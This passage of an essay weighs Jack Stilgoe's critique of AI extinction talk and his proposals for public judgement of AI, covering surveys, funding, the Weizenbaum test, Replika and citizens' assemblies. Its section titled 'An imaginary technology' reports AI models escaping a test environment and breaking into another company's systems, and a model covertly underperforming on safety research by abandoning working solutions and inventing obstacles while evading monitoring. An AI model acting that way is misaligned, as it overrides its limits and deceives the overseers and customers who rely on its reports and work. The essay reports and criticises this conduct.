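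The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Only the second study gave any real hint of distraction. In that study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result just missed the usual threshold for significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses (*p* = 0.051). In the third study, which had 4,800 participants, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance.

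This is good evidence that a few headlines do not make people forget about bias or job losses. It also supports Stilgoe's view of what people care about, because participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. But his complaint was mainly about governments, funders and the media. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes the same distinction and notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

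British government spending partly supports his complaint. In 2023 the government committed £100 million to a taskforce on the most capable models, which became the AI Safety Institute. That was about three times the budget of the responsible AI programme he helps to lead. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed official attention, but the government was turning towards crime and national security, so extinction scenarios are at most a partial explanation.

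The effect of private funding is harder to judge. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, report that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research. They think such funding gives one group outsized influence over policy. But it displaced research on other problems, such as discrimination, only if the foundation would otherwise have paid for that research, and a donor who mainly wants to prevent extinction might well have spent the money on pandemics instead.

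### What AI researchers worry about

Stilgoe and his colleagues at UCL also investigated whether prominent people who warn of extinction speak for their field. In summer 2024 they invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers to take a survey, and received 4,260 usable responses. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), which Stilgoe co-wrote, reports that only 3% of respondents named existential risk when asked what one thing most worried them about AI. The paper calls this "a corrective" to AI safety's focus on speculative, long-term risks.

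The result is less striking alongside the neighbouring categories. In the full table in Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, existential risk accounts for 3.4% of the 3,718 written answers. Another 4.0% concerned alignment and control, 2.0% advanced AI such as superintelligence, and 1.0% human disempowerment. Together these make up 10.4%, or a little less if some answers fell into more than one category, which is about the same as the largest single worry, malicious use (10.6%). Karanam acknowledges that the 3% figure is incomplete. Grouping the answers differently also raises the total for other worries, since nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned some form of misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

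A bigger problem is that naming a top worry is different from estimating how likely a catastrophe is. In an older survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine learning researcher gave human-level AI a 5% chance of leading to an outcome such as extinction. Someone could hold that view and still name misinformation as their top worry, because misinformation is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues object to surveys that ask for such probabilities because they think these surveys treat researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and hide researchers' uncertainty. This objection is reasonable, but it also applies to reassuring answers. If researchers cannot predict a catastrophe, their lack of worry is weak evidence that there will not be one.

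Their lack of worry may also come from unfamiliarity with AI safety ideas. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those who knew least about these ideas were the least concerned. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, so this does not show that knowledge causes concern.

One result of the UCL survey is less comfortable for Stilgoe's own programme. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, found that researchers tended to attribute public doubts to ignorance and wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream". Replacing a few company leaders with thousands of ordinary researchers would therefore make the debate more varied but not much more democratic.

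### How unlikely a disaster has to be

In March 2024 Stilgoe presented *How real is the existential threat from AI?* on BBC Radio 4. The programme's description included the question of why money was going to "a problem that isn't real", and a podcast listing began with the words "AI can't kill us". The BBC may have written both, but Stilgoe himself used phrases such as "science-fiction scenarios", which also imply that catastrophe is too unlikely to deserve much attention.

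Häggström complains that critics of AI safety rarely explain which step of the argument for existential risk is wrong. Stilgoe doesn't explain this in his 2017 interview or his 2023 article. He came closer in the 2026 survey paper, which borrows the idea of AI as "normal technology" from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt and keep people in control. This is a proper counterargument, but it depends on a forecast about the speed of change, and Stilgoe is usually wary of forecasts.

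The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly objected to a similar dismissal in 2023, when a *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Price (2023) then developed the point alone in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per ten million flights as a rough guide, and treats it as an upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species.

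With eight billion people alive, a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction corresponds to 800 expected deaths, and a 1% chance to 80 million. Loi and colleagues object to such calculations because they often include enormous numbers of future people, whose interests then outweigh every present concern, and because the probabilities are only personal judgements. The first objection does not affect the figures here, which count only people now alive. The second is correct, but it also makes the risk harder to dismiss, since nobody can show by guessing that it is below one in ten million.

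Price shows that the risk deserves serious attention, but not how much to spend on it or who should decide. His main example even supports Stilgoe on that last question. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Managers who wanted the launch to go ahead overruled the engineers who had warned against it.

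If the existential risk from AI is real, Stilgoe's case against letting companies write their own rules becomes stronger, because their mistakes could kill people who never agreed to the risk. His question about who benefits when the technology works is unaffected. His suspicion of technical answers is only partly justified, since someone would still have to solve alignment as an engineering problem even if politicians decided whether to build the system. The argument that extinction risk draws attention away from other harms is weakened most, because attention to a real danger of extinction would be justified. The remaining complaint would be that governments were neglecting other harms as well.

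### An imaginary technology

Stilgoe warned in 2023 that governments fixated on utopias or extinction might end up "governing an imaginary technology rather than a real one". Events in 2026 have made that warning harder to maintain, although Stilgoe has not made this comparison himself. Riemer and Peter (2026) recount in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face.

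In November OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which describes how its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as research to make AI more capable. An earlier model had shown almost no gap. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the behaviour. The company could not find the exact cause, but it found a link to the model's ethical doubts about the work, and it thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks.

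None of this comes close to extinction. But critics used to call this sort of thing science fiction, and a machine that secretly works against its instructions now exists in a commercial product. This already counts as a harm by any ordinary standard, because customers who pay for work need to know whether the system is doing it as well as it can.

In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Stilgoe can fairly take the low estimate as support for attending to other harms now, but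 the estimate depends mainly on the models' limited capabilities, which Anthropic and its competitors are working to increase.

Stilgoe made his broadest charge in a conference abstract, *Global risks and the organised irresponsibility of artificial intelligence* (2024). He argued that people were imagining AI's risks and responsibilities in ways that serve "a technoscientific elite", and he included the new research communities around "safety" and "alignment" in this criticism. "Organised irresponsibility" is the sociologist Ulrich Beck's term for arrangements in which institutions produce risks that nobody can be held accountable for. For example, if many factories pollute a river, each can obey its permit, and a person who falls ill cannot prove which one was to blame.

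The abstract is too short to show how this works in AI, but METR's review is an example. Anthropic assessed its own models and METR checked the assessment. Some of what METR saw was missing from the public version, and it made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. METR cannot stop a release, much as the NTSB could not order Tesla to change Autopilot. Even if everyone in this arrangement does their job conscientiously, there may be nobody with both the evidence and the authority to block a release.

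Stilgoe's description of AI safety as serving an elite is too broad. METR belongs to that field and used the field's methods to publicly criticise one of the richest AI companies. A regulator that wanted to hold Anthropic to account would need people who could do the same work and a legal right to see what the company left out.

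## Public judgement of AI: the Weizenbaum test and citizens' assemblies

Stilgoe has wanted the public to help judge technologies since long before he wrote about AI. In the 2000s he worked at Demos, which argued that citizens should discuss the aims of research before scientists and companies had committed themselves. His two main proposals for AI, the Weizenbaum test of 2023 and the citizens' assemblies he called for in 2024, grew out of that work and share some of its difficulties.

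### Moving the public upstream

British scientists first responded to public mistrust by trying to teach people more science. A Royal Society report of 1985 made this part of every scientist's professional duty. This approach assumed that people doubt science because they don't know enough about it, a belief critics call the deficit model. Teaching people more science did not prevent rows over mad cow disease and genetically modified (GM) crops. By 2000 a House of Lords committee had detected "a new mood for dialogue", and focus groups and citizens' juries followed.

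In the Demos pamphlet *See-through Science*, Wilsdon and Willis (2004) argued that public dialogue repeated much of the old mistake because experts still chose the question, which was usually whether a technology was safe. They cite Lancaster University research that found the public also wanted to know who would take responsibility for surprises and whether those people could be trusted.

The discussions also came too late or had no link to policymaking. Britain held its national debate on GM crops in 2003, after companies and institutions had made their commitments. In 1994, a panel of ordinary citizens spent three days questioning experts on plant biotechnology in front of an audience of more than 300, but nobody had arranged for its conclusions to reach policymakers. One commentator called it an admirable initiative in "a political cul-de-sac".

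Wilsdon and Willis proposed upstream engagement instead, so that people could ask, early enough for the answers to matter, who needs a technology, who controls it and who benefits from it. The idea caught on quickly. In its ten-year science strategy, also published in 2004, the government promised upstream debate, and nanotechnology was the obvious field in which to try it.

Stilgoe joined the argument in 2005 as a co-author of the next pamphlet, *The Public Value of Science*, which raised the concern that engagement had become a busy profession with little effect on how scientists worked. The nanoscientist Richard Jones agreed in *Uncertainties about public engagement*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, but thought the pamphlet neglected the market. He wrote that young people might say nanotechnology should help to end world poverty and then spend their money on iPods. Wilsdon, a co-author,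 accepted the criticism in a comment. He added that Demos had spent six months looking for a company to join the Nanodialogues, a series of public discussions that Stilgoe ran, but found none willing.

Stilgoe, Lock and Wilsdon (2014) accepted in *Why should we promote public engagement with science?* that advocates like themselves could be accused of promising too much. They had seen dialogues open up surprising discussions that institutions took seriously, but they had also seen institutions use dialogue to win trust for a decision already made, or to extract a consensus that hid disagreement. The groups looked "microscopic" beside global science, and nearly all of them dealt with universities and public bodies, although most innovation happens in companies. They also found themselves advising enthusiastic officials on when not to engage the public. AI is a hard case for public engagement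 because private companies lead its development and move fast.

### A test named after a critic

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machine intelligence by imitation. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine does well if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. Chatbots can now pass as human in this test. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute conversations when it was prompted to adopt a humanlike persona.

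Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had seen people attribute human qualities to a far simpler program. His ELIZA, published in 1966, picked out keywords and turned users' sentences back into questions. One version, called DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. Floyd, who knew Weizenbaum from the early 1970s, recalls in *From Joseph Weizenbaum to ChatGPT* (2023) that he was shocked that users told the program their secrets, that practising psychotherapists thought a better version could automate therapy, and that many people took it for the beginnings of a general understanding of language. Weizenbaum became one of AI's best-known critics.

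For Turing, a convincing imitation was evidence of intelligence. Weizenbaum came to see it as a reason to worry about the people it convinced. In his 2023 essay for *Science*, *We need a Weizenbaum test for AI*, Stilgoe took up two of Weizenbaum's own questions, "Is it good? Do we need it?", and proposed judging AI by its public value. A published commentary on the essay, IGC Publishing's *Testing AI, Students, 3*, lists six questions:

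1. Who gains from the technology?
2. Who pays for it or suffers from it?
3. How will it affect people not yet born?
4. How will it change economies, international security and people's idea of what being human means?
5. Can society undo it?
6. Where should society limit its use?

The first two questions come almost directly from the Demos pamphlets. The fifth is Collingridge's dilemma as a question, since a society that cannot undo a technology must be more careful about introducing it.

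### The questions applied to Replika

Replika is a companion chatbot that the American company Luka released in 2017. Users give it a name and a face and talk to it as a friend or, usually with a paid subscription, as a romantic partner.

Some users benefit from Replika. In a Stanford survey of 1,006 students who used the chatbot, 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey covered only users and relied on self-reports, so it cannot show how many people the chatbot left worse off. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italians' data, citing the risks to children and emotionally fragile people and the lack of any real age check.

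Replika shows why the fifth question, about reversibility, is useful. Luka removed erotic role-play from the chatbot at about the same time. The change was technically easy, but many users grieved as if they had lost a partner, and within weeks the company restored the feature for existing customers. A regulator who had asked the fifth question before the launch might have required notice before major changes to a companion's personality. The sixth question leads fairly directly to age limits, and California's AI rules now include Adam's Law, on companion chatbots that children use.

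The questions are less helpful for deciding whether adults should have Replika at all. A lonely user, a worried parent and Luka's investors would each give a different answer about who benefits, and the list includes no rule for whose answer counts. It also sets no limit on acceptable harm, so it is unclear whether the chatbot would pass if it helped 3% of users through a crisis and made another 3% more isolated.

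IGC Publishing therefore denies that this is a test. It complains that the proposal has no grading scale or reference answers, that different people would reach different results for the same system, and that the questions rest on moral judgements. The first complaint is fair, but the last would disqualify much ordinary regulation. A drug regulator also makes a value judgement when it decides that a treatment's benefits justify its side effects. But the regulator has standards of evidence, a named body that decides, and the power to refuse. Even the stage-gate for the SPICE balloon had a panel, and a funder that could act on its verdict. In 2024 Stilgoe suggested a body of that kind, and the six questions would make a good agenda for it.

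### Companies that consult the public

In *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens' assemblies can help*, Stilgoe (2024) first quoted Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who had said on television that "there's no way a nonindustry person can understand what is possible". Stilgoe replied that if AI is the next industrial revolution, as Schmidt believes, it is too important to leave to technology companies. A very small group was making the decisions, and he wanted "a large dose of public participation". In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lot hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations.

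Some companies had already begun to consult the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", the list of principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. Participants voted on statements such as "AI should be interesting" and could add their own. One wrote that AI "should not spread Marxist communistic ideology". Anthropic trained an experimental model on the principles with broad support, and this model showed less bias on standard tests than one trained on the company's own list. The exercise had little effect on the commercial product, with Anthropic saying in March 2024 that it had added one of the resulting principles, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

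OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, also from 2023, paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build ways of asking the public how AI should behave. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who advised the programme, complains in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) that it "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support". In a modest follow-up in 2025, OpenAI compared the preferences of about 1,000 people with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It adopted some of the changes this suggested and rejected others.

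Stilgoe welcomed these efforts but wrote that the companies "are interested in questions of design, not regulation". They ask how a chatbot should talk, but not whether schools should use it or who should pay when it does harm. He also objected to their hope of finding one set of human values to align their systems with, writing that "politics is rarely that neat".

Anthropic's method shows what he means. The company sorted participants into groups by how they voted and favoured statements that did well in every group, so statements that divided people tended to drop out. This is a sensible way to choose a chatbot's manners but a poor way to settle a conflict over jobs or policing, where politics has to deal with the disagreement. Still, a company that sells one model to millions of people has to give it some default behaviour, and asking 1,000 outsiders is better than asking none. Landemore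 notes that when Anthropic replaced Claude's constitution in January 2026, a small internal team wrote the new one with input from the model and a few outside experts. The company did not use public input for that version, although it had already shown that such input could work.

### Two juries on explanation

In 2019, health researchers in Manchester and the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, ran two citizens' juries on whether AI systems should have to explain their decisions. Each jury had 18 members, recruited to reflect the wider population, and met for five days.

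The jurors heard from expert witnesses and then considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding whether to send offenders to a rehabilitation programme. For each use they voted on three systems, the most accurate of which provided the least explanation for its decisions. In the two medical cases they preferred accuracy. In recruitment and criminal justice they gave explanation at least as much weight, partly because rejected applicants could learn from an explanation and partly because explanations would make bias easier to find.

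The regulator reported the findings and drew on them, along with other research, in guidance it published in 2020 with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. Under the guidance, which is not binding, the explanation organisations owe people depends on the setting and on what is at stake. The organisers had chosen the trade-off in advance, so the jurors were not deciding whether AI should help to judge offenders in the first place. In 2004, Demos had made the same complaint about public dialogues.

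### Expertise, speed and scale

The juries are a reasonable answer to Schmidt. Jurors did not need to understand a neural network to see that a stroke patient and a rejected job applicant want different things from it. The public discussions that the polling company Mori held for the Royal Society's 2017 review of machine learning provide similar evidence. According to *AI needs to serve people, science, and society*, the participants "offered sensible opinions", though that judgement comes from people who favour such exercises.

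Schmidt's argument is stronger on technical questions. An assembly could not work out why GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research, and it would meet too slowly to handle an emergency. But it could decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable and what officials may do in a crisis, and judge afterwards whether they had kept to those limits.

Citizens' assemblies are slow, expensive and hard to scale, as DemNext, an organisation that promotes them, acknowledges in its announcement *New Paper*. It reports that more than 1,000 assemblies, juries and similar panels have met around the world. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, describes a trade-off between small groups that discuss an issue well and large consultations that reach many people but learn little from each.

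A small assembly can leave out some groups by chance. If 99 members are drawn purely at random, a group that makes up 1% of the population has a 0.99^99 chance, or about 37%, of having no member. Organisers can reserve places by age, sex or region, but only for characteristics they thought of in advance, and the people whom a particular AI system harms may have nothing else in common.

Landemore's plan is an attempt to get both speed and depth. It has three stages:

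- AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. This could produce a draft "global constitution" within months.
- Participants would then discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as moderators, and correct it.
- Local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could amend or replace the text.

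The second stage has a precedent. In 2022 Meta brought nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries into small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality, and it later held two forums on generative AI with more than 1,000 people each. The first stage has only a partial precedent. Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in a week, but it asked how they used AI and what they hoped for from it, rather than having them draft rules together.

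### Sponsors and power

The plan's speed depends on the companies it is meant to constrain. They would ask their users the questions, and their models would summarise the answers. Landemore acknowledges that the users may not represent humanity and that models tend to narrow the world's range of moral views. She suggests having several models debate the text, which would leave a record of the positions they abandoned, but she admits that a few laboratories would still control all the models. She wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies do not own the process. This safeguard is sensible, but it comes after the first draft will already have shaped the discussion. Stilgoe and his co-authors warned in 2014 about institutions that consult the public in ways that suit them, and the first stage of this plan seems especially vulnerable to this.

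Governments that sponsor a consultation have an interest in its results too. In October 2026 California published the results of a statewide AI consultation open to any resident. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three most popular themes as accountability for companies that cause harm, protection from AI's demands on resources, and rules for where and how people can use it safely. Two state agencies are developing the programme with outside partners, including Stanford and Berkeley. But Governor Gavin Newsom launched it and announced the findings, and his office presented them as adding to his existing AI policies. The participants chose themselves, so they may have cared more about AI than other Californians do. The state says the recommendations will "help guide policy decisions", which doesn't oblige it to adopt any of them.

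An assembly without power can still matter if somebody has to act on its advice. Landemore cites Ireland and France as proof that assemblies work, but their outcomes differed. Ireland's assembly recommended ending the constitutional ban on abortion, parliament called a referendum, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters agreed. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the climate proposals of 150 citizens "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. The French group worked at least as hard as the Irish one, but its proposals depended on the president's goodwill, whereas the Irish recommendation went to a binding vote.

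Landemore doesn't expect her global constitution to be enforceable. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but campaigners have used against them for decades. That comparison supports the plan in the long run, but it is much less reassuring if, as she also argues, there may be only a few years to act.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, gives an assembly a more specific task, which is to help rival AI companies and governments trust each other enough to slow down. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said in September that development should slow down, but each company and each government fears that its rivals would carry on. Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, a game theory situation where everyone does best by cooperating but will cooperate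 only if they trust the others to. Suppose a joint slowdown is worth 10 to each side, racing is worth 6 whatever the other side does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A side should then slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do the same. Outside evaluators could raise that confidence by checking what the laboratories are doing. But the companies engage the evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so Landemore and Tang want a global assembly, independent of companies and governments, to act as a witness that every side could believe.

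This would give somebody outside the industry a say in what counts as safe enough, a question that OpenAI's proposed limits left open. It works only if the race is a stag hunt. If racing ahead of a rival that has slowed down were worth 12 instead of 6, each side would do better to race, whatever it believed about the other, and no witness could change that. An assembly might still persuade voters to demand a treaty with penalties, but the governments of the United States and China would have to agree to the treaty and enforce it.
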